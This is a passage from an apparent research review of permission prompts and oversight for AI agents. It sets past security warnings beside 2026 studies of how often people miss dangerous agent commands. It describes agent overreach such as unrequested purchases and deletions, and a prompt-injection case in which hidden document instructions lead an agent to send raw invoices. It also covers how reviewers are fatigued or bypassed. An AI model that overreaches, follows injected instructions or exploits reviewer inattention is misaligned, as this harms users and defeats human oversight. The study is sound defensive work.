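Chrome offered no way past an SSL warning on some sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Some of these sites used HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a standard that lets a website require browsers to connect only over a valid secure connection. If the certificate check fails, the browser blocks the page and gives the user no button for continuing. Chrome had a built-in list of such sites, and it also "pinned" the certificates it would accept for some sites. Akhawe and Felt found that 20% of Chrome's SSL warnings offered no bypass, compared with 1% of Firefox's.

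HSTS lets a site's operator, rather than its visitors, decide whether a certificate error should block access. Visitors can't tell a misconfigured server from an attack, but the operator knows whether the certificate should be valid and can repair it. But an operator's mistake locks out every visitor until somebody fixes it. Akhawe and Felt measured how often users met a block of this kind, not how many attacks it stopped.

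Companies could use the same arrangement with agents. A developer who is asked in the middle of another task to let an agent delete tables from a production database may not know whether an agent should ever do that. The person who runs the database knows, and can block such deletions on the server if they should never happen.

### Windows asks for consent

Before Windows Vista, most home computers had a single account with full administrator rights, so every program the user started could change the whole system. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which runs programs with ordinary rights until the user consents to a system-wide change.

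Fathi's *User Account Control*, published in October 2008, reported data from users who had agreed to share it with Microsoft. People using administrator accounts at home approved 89% of the prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update. Fathi, who led development of the core operating system, was concerned that they were approving out of habit. Approval rates alone don't show whether they were, but a laboratory study gave better evidence. Only 13% of its participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. In later tests of new designs for Windows 7, 83% could explain the prompt. Fathi doesn't give the number of participants in either study.

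The prompts had a clearer effect on software makers. In Vista's first months, 775,312 different programs and tasks triggered UAC prompts. By August 2008 the number had fallen to 168,149, largely because developers had rewritten programs to run without administrator rights they didn't need. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%. The second decline may be partly due to computers getting older, since people install most of their software when a machine is new.

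Prompts annoyed customers, which gave developers a reason to ask for less access, and Microsoft tried to preserve that incentive. Users had been asking since Vista's trial version for a list of programs that could skip the prompt. In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, Russinovich explains that Microsoft refused because developers might add their own programs to the list and never fix them. Allow rules in an agent harness carry a similar risk, because they give a tool's maker less reason to reduce the access the tool needs.

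Microsoft exempted many of Windows's own components from the User Account Control (UAC) prompt in Windows 7. By Fathi's count, Windows itself had been causing about 40% of all UAC prompts, and Russinovich writes that the vast majority of users didn't read them.

Microsoft first planned to make UAC a security boundary in Vista. According to Russinovich, it dropped that goal because a real boundary would have made Windows harder to use and broken existing programs. Programs with administrator rights shared settings with ordinary ones, for example, and malware already running under the user's account could exploit this. Malware could also steal or delete all of the user's own data without administrator rights, and so could an agent running under a developer's account.

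### Administrator protection

Microsoft has since returned to its original plan for Vista. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes a Windows 11 feature that handles each request for administrator rights through a hidden, separate account. The user confirms the request with Windows Hello, which checks a PIN, fingerprint or face. Windows then gives the program administrator rights under the hidden account only until the program closes. No Windows components are exempt. Microsoft calls the separation a new security boundary and promises to fix reported flaws in it, which it does not do by default for UAC.

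The separation causes some of the compatibility problems that Microsoft wanted to avoid in Vista. Settings don't carry over between a program's ordinary and administrator sessions, and users may have to sign in to company services again. Microsoft advises against using the feature on computers that need its virtual machine software or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which many developers use.

These problems may help explain the slow release. Microsoft included the feature in an October 2025 update, then withdrew it. It brought the feature back for testers in March 2026 (*Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7961 (Beta Channel)*, 2026). According to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026), dated 29 September, the feature is part of Windows 11 but is off unless an organisation enables it.

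Administrator protection stops malware from interfering with a program the user has approved. It can't stop the user from approving a malicious program, because the decision still depends on a prompt. A fingerprint check confirms the user's identity, but the user may still approve a request they don't understand.

### Macros in Office documents

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. For years, attackers emailed documents with malicious macros and relied on recipients to click a button labelled "Enable Content". In 2022 Microsoft began removing that button for files from the internet. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, users instead see a message that macros are blocked and a "Learn More" button, which opens an article about the risks. The article includes instructions for people who need the macro, so users can still get past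 the block, but it takes more than one click.

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the security company Proofpoint, reported that the use of macros in the email attack campaigns the company tracks fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reported that the number of campaigns using VBA macros, the main kind, fell from just under 70 to just over 21.

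Much of the fall happened before the block had reached everyone. Microsoft had announced the change for an older kind of macro in October 2021 and for VBA in February 2022, but it was still introducing the VBA block when Proofpoint's period ended. It then paused the block in July after customers complained, and announced on its blog on 20 July that the rollout was resuming (Kellie_msft, 2022, *Helping users stay safe*). Attackers may have prepared for the block, or some of the decline may have had other causes, since the numbers were so small that a few groups changing their methods could make a large difference.

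Attackers also moved to other file types. Over the same period, campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, which hold other files, rose by 175%, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*. Wixey, in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, reported that Sophos, another security company, saw a similar shift. The percentages don't show whether total attacks fell. If there had been 28 container and shortcut campaigns at the start, a 175% increase would have added 49, enough to replace all the VBA campaigns that disappeared. The figures also don't measure how many people opened the files or lost data, because they count only campaigns.

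This affects the estimate of how many dangerous actions a boundary stops. A boundary that stops 80% of them today may stop far fewer after attackers have studied it. Its success against honest mistakes should be more stable, because people who make mistakes aren't trying to get around it. For overreach, the stability is probably somewhere in between.

### Drug alerts that doctors can't easily dismiss

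Hospital ordering systems warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right. For example, a doctor may already know about the interaction and be monitoring the patient for it.

In a trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger alert at two hospitals in Philadelphia. The alert concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a control group or to a group that received a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order with very limited exceptions.

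The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% of 148 cases in the control group. Because the trial was randomised, the alert is the most likely reason for the difference. But the trial ended early, after the block delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others, all of whom needed treatment immediately.

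At the control group's rate, about 85 fewer of the 194 alerts would have led to the response the researchers wanted. With four harmful delays, that is about one for every 21 orders changed. On those figures, the block would be worthwhile only if more than about one in 21 of the prevented combinations would have caused comparable harm. The trial can't show whether that is so, because it measured only prescribing. Four delays are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a block can injure patients it is meant to protect.

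### Secrets in code

GitHub, the code-hosting service, uses a softer block for passwords, keys and access tokens that developers accidentally leave in their code. When a developer uploads changes, its push protection feature looks for text in the format of a known credential and rejects the upload if it finds any. The developer can remove the secret and try again, or bypass the block by choosing a reason. The developer can say that the secret is only used in tests, that the flagged text is not a secret, or that the secret is real and they will fix the problem later.

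GitHub records each bypass, and an organisation can require a second person to approve it. Administrators can see how many uploads GitHub blocked and how often developers bypassed the block. A high bypass rate could mean careless developers or an inaccurate detector, but leaked credentials are easier to check afterwards than most agent actions. GitHub can check some kinds of credential with the service that issued them to see whether they still work. If a credential still works, the developer probably published a usable secret, so an organisation can estimate how many of its bypasses were mistakes.

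### What makes a warning or a block work

The most successful browser warnings were rare. A Chrome user who saw one SSL warning a month would need more than eight years to see 100, while a developer using an agent may see 100 permission prompts in a day. The malware and phishing warnings were also almost always correct. Most permission prompts are false alarms, and a better layout can't make up for that.

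People also need a safe way to carry on. When GitHub rejects an upload because it contains a password, the developer can remove the password and upload the rest, but a user who refuses permission to run `cargo build` is left without a built program. A harness could offer to run the build in a sandbox that hides the user's keys, so the user would give up much less by choosing the safe option.

The evidence on making a bypass harder is mixed. Felt and colleagues report that extra steps had raised adherence to browser warnings by 2% to 15%, depending on how complicated each step was. But Akhawe and Felt found that about 85% of Firefox users who reached the final confirmation of an SSL exception went through with it. Extra effort may persuade undecided people, but it seems to do little once they have made up their minds. It can also lead users to remove the control, as some experienced Vista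 users did by turning UAC off. Extra steps are therefore easier to justify for an action that comes up once a month than for one that comes up every hour.

How long an action can wait matters most when the action is blocked. Deleting an old branch can usually wait until a colleague has checked it. But if a block prevents an agent from undoing a faulty update while customers are locked out, somebody needs to be available to lift the block quickly, or it may cause the kind of delay that ended the drug trial.

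Some users click through to danger even when a warning meets these conditions. The lowest click-through rate among the browser warnings was 7.2%.

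## Experiments with people approving agent actions

Several groups measured people's miss rate directly in 2026 by planting dangerous requests among an agent's permission prompts, and their results are far apart.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated reviewer would replace most permission prompts for individual and team subscribers. To support the change, it reported a study of 1,053 testers whom Anthropic had hired through a research vendor.

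The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

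| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the two totals and the two disagreements, and the other figures follow by subtraction. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and the tester would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer blocked alone. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught and 5% of those it let through, so the reviewer's misses may have been harder for people to recognise too. But a user who saw only the few commands a reviewer was unsure about might read them more carefully than these testers did.

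Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These figures compare different people, because each person saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when that command appeared. If it didn't, people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing the command, and this difference between the groups would explain part of the decline. Habituation would also produce a decline, but it can't explain why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command early in a session.

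Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands its reviewer or the testers blocked in this experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones, so the much higher catch rate of Anthropic's reviewer doesn't show how much useful work it would have stopped.

The testers didn't own the files, so they had little reason to protect them. Some may have assumed that a test environment was disposable, and approving a destructive command there can be a sensible way to finish the task. It is also unclear how many of them could read a shell command. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text, but Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, quotes a chart caption that calls them "paid developers".

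### An assistant that does more than it should

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had requested.

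Each participant used one of three permission systems. Thirty-four people used per-action approval, allowing or denying each of the 18 actions themselves. Another 44 used automated review, in which a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the user. The remaining 35 wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

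People blocked 59.6% of overreach actions when they approved each action individually, 53.9% with automated review, and 39.6% with their own rules. In automated review, the model referred all seven overreach actions to people, so the 53.9% also measures human decisions.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
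|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

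Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant could want the phone call or the insurance without having asked for it. Excluding the phone call raises the block rate under per-action approval from 59.6% to 67.6%. Permanently deleting a work record is closer to the harm that permission prompts are meant to prevent, and about a third of participants approved it even when they had to decide on every action.

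### Why people's own rules blocked the least

Participants mostly wrote rules that postponed the decision. Of their 140 rules, 114 said "ask", 16 said "never" and only 10 said "allow".

The 35 people faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 to a prompt, where people approved 133 and refused 66. So 148 overreach actions ran, most of them after a person approved them at a prompt.

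When a prompt appeared, people who had set their own rules approved overreach 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% under per-action approval. This may be partly because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But that can't explain the whole difference, since 60% of the overreach ran under people's own rules even counting everything the "never" rules blocked.

Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. Yan's data can't show whether this happened, but some participants were more permissive than they had said they would be. Before the day began, all participants answered questions about what an assistant should do without asking. In 56 cases, a participant with an "ask" rule answered "never" about an overreach action and later got a prompt for it. Participants approved 24 of those actions.

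The rules were also broad. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had requested. "Never" rules blocked 11 required actions. For private information, "never" would not have blocked any required actions, because both actions involving it were overreach. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages. They didn't know in advance what the assistant would need, so "ask" may have seemed reasonable.

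A stored rule set to "ask" only triggers another permission prompt, though it can look like a security boundary in a settings menu. Participants reported no less control with their own rules than with the other systems, so they probably wouldn't have noticed that their rules gave weaker protection.

Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random, then recruited more people only for the group with its own rules, so the full sample was not fully randomized. In the original random sample, that group had 16 people and blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the per-action group (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2 points). In the full sample, the adjusted difference was 20.1 points, so the later recruits don't account for the result. The difference between people's own rules and automated review is less certain because it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected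 for multiple comparisons.

### Showing what an action would do

The text of a permission prompt can matter as much as the user's attention. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

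Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about office tasks, and half of the requests were malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
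| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last design showed the user's instruction at the top and, just above the buttons, one sentence about what the action would do. In the auditor case, that sentence explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows. It didn't state that this broke the instruction, so the user still had to compare the two.

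Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them better seemed to help a little more, lowering unsafe approvals by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it may have had no effect. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests whether or not the facts were better organised.

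Better information also takes longer to read. The last design added about 17 seconds to the median decision, which would come to 117 hours a year for a developer who sees 25,000 prompts. The prompt also has to describe the consequences correctly. Participants saw correct descriptions, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the monitoring software separately, it flagged only 107 of 120 violations.

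People can also miss information that is already on the screen. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 35.0% of commands that went outside the task, such as reading stored cloud credentials. They missed 52.5% of familiar-looking commands that ran a harmful script, even though the script's contents appeared in the history just above the prompt.

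Players also blocked safe commands that looked dangerous. They refused to let the agent delete old build files, a routine step, 45% of the time. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The players chose to play a game about spotting threats, so the comparison between kinds of command is more useful than the overall miss rate.

An interrupting alert seems to work better than a notice, but only if people can check what it warns about. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to complete everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Of those who saw a single notice at the start, 8.6% later reported something unusual or said they were unsure, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a constant reminder beside the agent's replies and 25.0% of those who got an alert that stopped the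 work when a reply looked suspicious.

The alert raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40% when they were checking a cover letter, but only from 7.9% to 15% when they were comparing travel options, which took more work. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing the warnings, which they took as a sign of a careful system. These comparisons are rough because the paper gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 in its methods but 183, 60 and 60 in its results. It also didn't measure whether people stopped the problems they noticed.

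*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that people depend on visible signs of trouble. In the study, 36 people supervised a coding agent. They readily found faults that made a visible test fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident. They were judging finished code, but a dangerous command in a permission prompt also shows no visible failure, because it has not run yet.

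An agent's own explanation may make people less critical. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a trial with 50 professional analysts, using a coin flip to decide which of two reasonable options an agent would favour. The analysts followed the agent's preference on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Neither option was wrong, so following the agent wasn't necessarily an error. But if an agent can persuade specialists this easily, a permission prompt should not rely on the agent's account of why its action is safe. Hossain and colleagues avoided this by taking the facts from a separate record of the agent's actions.

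### When to ask, and how often

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent should pause for confirmation during a task or only at the end. They built a model that schedules pauses to minimize the expected total time. For each possible pause, the model adds up the time the user needs to check the work and the expected time for everything that follows. If the work is correct, the agent continues to the next pause. Otherwise, the user finds and corrects the first wrong step, and the agent repeats the steps after it. The model finds the best schedule by working backwards from the end of the task.

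Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents as they filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Pausing during the task cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. Each check was also 38% shorter, because people had less work to review at once.

The benefit of pauses depended on when the agent went wrong. They reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so the saving would be smaller with a more reliable agent.

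Permission prompts and these pauses also serve different purposes. Zhou and colleagues measured how long people took to repair mistakes, all of which were repairable. An agent has to ask the user before deleting the only copy of a file, even if a later pause would save time.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied another way to time approval. Participants watched a video of a web agent at work, and letting it play counted as approval, so anyone who looked away would approve everything. Compared with doing the tasks themselves, overseeing the agent helped participants avoid manipulative website designs, but it also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

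There is less evidence on how the number of prompts affects safety. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled a reviewer who gets tired and calculated that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about fewer, but this was not an experiment with people. Yan's study provides a small test. Automated review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and still passed all the overreach on to people, who did not block more of it. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a developer who sees 100 a day.

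### Why people blocked 13.6% in one study and 59.6% in another

Anthropic's result and Yan's per-action group differ by 46 percentage points. Unexpectedly, the people who saw clearly dangerous commands blocked a much smaller share than the people who saw requests for travel insurance. No experiment has isolated the cause, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

The share of bad actions is a plausible explanation. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous prompt after a series of ordinary ones, while 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach. The search experiments found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In Wauters's game, about 34% of commands were threats, and players blocked roughly two thirds of those threats. But when automated review raised the share of overreach among Yan's prompts from 39% to 70%, people did not block more. A large effect is still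 possible at much lower shares, where the search experiments found one.

Describing actions in plain language could also help. Yan's participants read "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", while Anthropic's testers saw a command. Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals when prompts gave more information. Zhong and colleagues found that 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging files involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. However, players in Wauters's game blocked 88.3% of obviously destructive commands even without a plain-language description. People who are looking for danger can evidently recognise it in a raw command, at least when it is obvious.

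Session length probably explains little of the difference. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% even early in a session. If all 1,053 had performed at that level, the 46-point difference would have shrunk by only about 3 points.

The populations also differed. If Anthropic's testers were developers, their expertise should have helped them, although Li and colleagues found no sign that technical experts were more alert. With only the opening notice, 6.8% of experts noticed a problem, compared with 9.6% of other users. A more important difference may be that the testers were paid to work through sessions in somebody else's test environment, where they gained no obvious benefit from stopping to question a command.

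The participants also had different jobs. Anthropic's testers were doing a coding task, and the prompts interrupted it. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Before they began, they had answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, and five of those described something the user had not asked for, so they had just been thinking about overreach. This seems at least as likely an explanation as the wording or the share of bad actions, and it would also fit the high block rates in Wauters's game.

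A developer's ordinary work resembles the Anthropic study more closely, since the prompts are technical, danger is rare and approving commands isn't the main job. But developers risk losing their own files, which may make them more careful than the testers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual requests as they come up during real work. Without such a study, 13.6% is a better guide than 59.6% to how much a busy developer would block, but the true figure could be much higher.

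## What users do in deployed products: approval rates, allow rules and bypass modes

Companies that make coding agents have records of how their customers answer permission prompts and which settings they change. Unlike the experiments with agents, these records cover people working on their own files. But they seldom show which approved actions were dangerous, and most of the published figures come from companies that were promoting an automated reviewer at the time.

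### Approval rates for commands and plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The two figures may not cover the same users or kinds of prompt, and newer models may have given people fewer reasons to refuse. Allow rules should have lowered the rate, because they remove the most routine prompts and leave the ones that deserve more thought.

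An approval rate proves little by itself, although Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed permission to run outside it, and each would have interrupted somebody if a person had been answering. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720, or 99%. The reviewer is a model and doesn't get bored, so the 99% probably reflects how harmless most requests are. At Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, the automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*), so its approval rate is close to that of Claude Code's users.

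Claude Code can also write a plan for a whole job and ask the user to accept it before work begins. Users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate for single prompts. They probably read plans more carefully, because a plan arrives when they are waiting for it, while prompts keep interrupting them during the work. Plans are also far less frequent than prompts, and each one describes in ordinary language what the whole job will change.

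But users may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the agent misunderstanding the request, picking a library they dislike or proposing too much work. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to get a second draft, and it wastes little work because the agent hasn't built anything yet. Users have fewer such reasons to reject a prompt to run the tests. If they had safety objections to 3% of plans and other objections to a further 36%, the whole gap would appear even if they read plans and prompts equally carefully.

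The 39% figure shows that users will say no when they object, but not that they would spot a dangerous step. A plan can also omit the detail that makes a step dangerous. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches on the remote server. A plan that said "delete old branches" would have looked fine to a user who was thinking of their local copies.

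### Allow rules and bypass mode

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for the shell, a share that was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, such as Python or Node.js. An interpreter runs whatever program it is given, including one the agent has just written, so a rule that allows every Python command is nearly as broad as one that allows the whole shell.

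It is unclear from the wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule had allowed practically anything. If they are shares of those with a rule, about 24% of all users had allowed practically anything.

Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of internal users at OpenAI had written similar rules, which allowed every command beginning with "python". These users work at an AI company, so unfamiliarity with agents probably doesn't explain the rules.

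Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This groups people who once stopped the prompts for a test command with people who never see a prompt. A more informative figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, though a few heavy users could account for much of that share. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these sessions ran inside a container or virtual machine, which it recommends for bypass mode. Those that did may have been safer than an ordinary session with prompts.

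Loosening the settings also affects the approval rate, because the rate leaves out actions that users decided in advance not to check. Users therefore allow more than 97% of the agent's actions.

Bypass mode removes more protection from users who would have read the prompts carefully. If a quarter of the 25 dangerous actions a year in the earlier example came up in bypass mode, a user who blocks 89% of the dangerous actions they see would let through about 8.3 a year instead of 2.75. For a user who blocks 13.6%, the number would rise only from 21.6 to about 22.5. Users who have stopped reading prompts lose little by turning them off because the prompts were giving them little protection.

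Vendors influence these choices too. The allow rules that Claude Code offers to save have to be broad enough to match the next variation of a command. Cursor put a pre-ticked box on its approval prompt that switched the user to automated review. Cursor staff acknowledged in a forum thread, *Run mode not respected*, that letting one approval change a global setting did not make consent clear enough. In another thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, they defended the suggestion to switch as safer for people who click "Run" on every command without thinking, but gave no figure for how many do.

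### Settings in public repositories

Settings files on GitHub show what permissions developers set, without relying on data from vendors. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 files in which Claude Code stores a developer's permissions for one project. The table shows how many of these files let the agent run each command without asking.

| Command | What it does | Share of files |
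|---|---|---|
| `find` | Searches for files | 29.0% |
| `rm` | Deletes files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Sends and fetches data over the network | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Uploads changes to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| `python` | Runs Python programs | 14.5% |
| `node` | Runs JavaScript programs | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Starts another shell | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule of any kind.

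Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so the people who published them may be less careful than most. UpGuard sometimes describes its counts as users, but it counted files, and one person may have several projects. An old file can also contain rules for a project that nobody works on any more.

The figure for `find` needs a correction. UpGuard counted the command as a risk because it can run another program on every file it finds. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) first made the same assumption in *Scanning the Harness*. They then noticed that, according to Claude Code's documentation, a general rule for `find` doesn't approve the forms that run other programs or delete files. Correcting the error removed 62 of their findings. They checked the documentation in September, eight months after UpGuard's report, so the exception may not have applied when some of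 the files UpGuard studied were in use.

Kapner and colleagues examined 2,660 public repositories with a working agent setup and found broad permission to run commands in the settings of 67, or 2.5%. Most of these repositories had no settings component, which helps explain why the share is far lower than UpGuard's figures. Among the 533 that had settings or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in a session), the share was 12.6%, close to UpGuard's figure for Python. Another 3.8% of all the setups gave broad permission through a skill, a reusable package of instructions for the agent. In Claude Code, that permission lasts only until the user's next message.

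Explicit limits are even rarer. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found declared permission boundaries in 31 of 6,145 public agent configuration files (0.5%), compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows, the files that specify which automated jobs GitHub runs. The program that searched the agent files was fragile and may have missed some boundaries, but it would have had to miss about 98% of them to explain the difference.

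Developers may write so few deny rules because of the limits of built-in controls, as well as carelessness. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and checked whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce the security rules in them. A deny rule can enforce "do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets or tokens", because none reads the contents of a commit. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. Many of the others depended on circumstances that a deny rule can't express, such as publishing a package only when making a release. Developers could still enforce some of the rules that lack a built-in control with their own scripts. The search found about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of files, so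 the estimate covers only the more plainly worded rules.

A broad allow rule can be part of a cautious setup. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a settings file that allows every shell command but turns on the sandbox and blocks the agent's web tools. Counting only allow rules would rank this research project among the most exposed, even though the sandbox limits what its commands can reach.

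### From approving actions to monitoring them

People who turn off prompts may still be watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some evidence of this in Claude Code usage from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

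Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but interruptions would probably have increased even if people were watching less, because users who turn prompts off can no longer object by refusing and have to interrupt instead. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

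The experienced users are also an unusual group. The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. People who used the agent occasionally or gave up on it would not have reached 750, so the trend may partly reflect which users stayed.

Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 user interruptions of agents by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14% the user had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about what they wanted. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action was not among the most common reasons.

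Monitoring works best when an agent goes wrong slowly. A user who sees it rewriting the wrong module can stop it after three files instead of thirty. But a command that deletes a database may finish before the user has read it, so for actions like that, being able to interrupt is a poor substitute for a permission prompt.

Other evidence also gives reason to doubt that people check agents more closely when they give them more freedom. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who gave agents more autonomy in planning, architecture and security work were more likely to approve actions without close review. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from companies, reports low human involvement in 83% of the longest turns and 9% of ordinary ones. That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jellyfish ends a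 turn when the user types something, so a long turn almost has to be one in which the user did little. A person who watched without typing would also count as uninvolved.

Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls made outside Claude Code by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and Claude sometimes misclassified calls with no human involvement as having some.

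About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. If that share held for a developer who sees 25,000 prompts a year, they would see 200 if asked only about irreversible actions, close to the 250 in the earlier example of a harness that asks less often. The share may be different in coding work.

### Harm in flagged sessions

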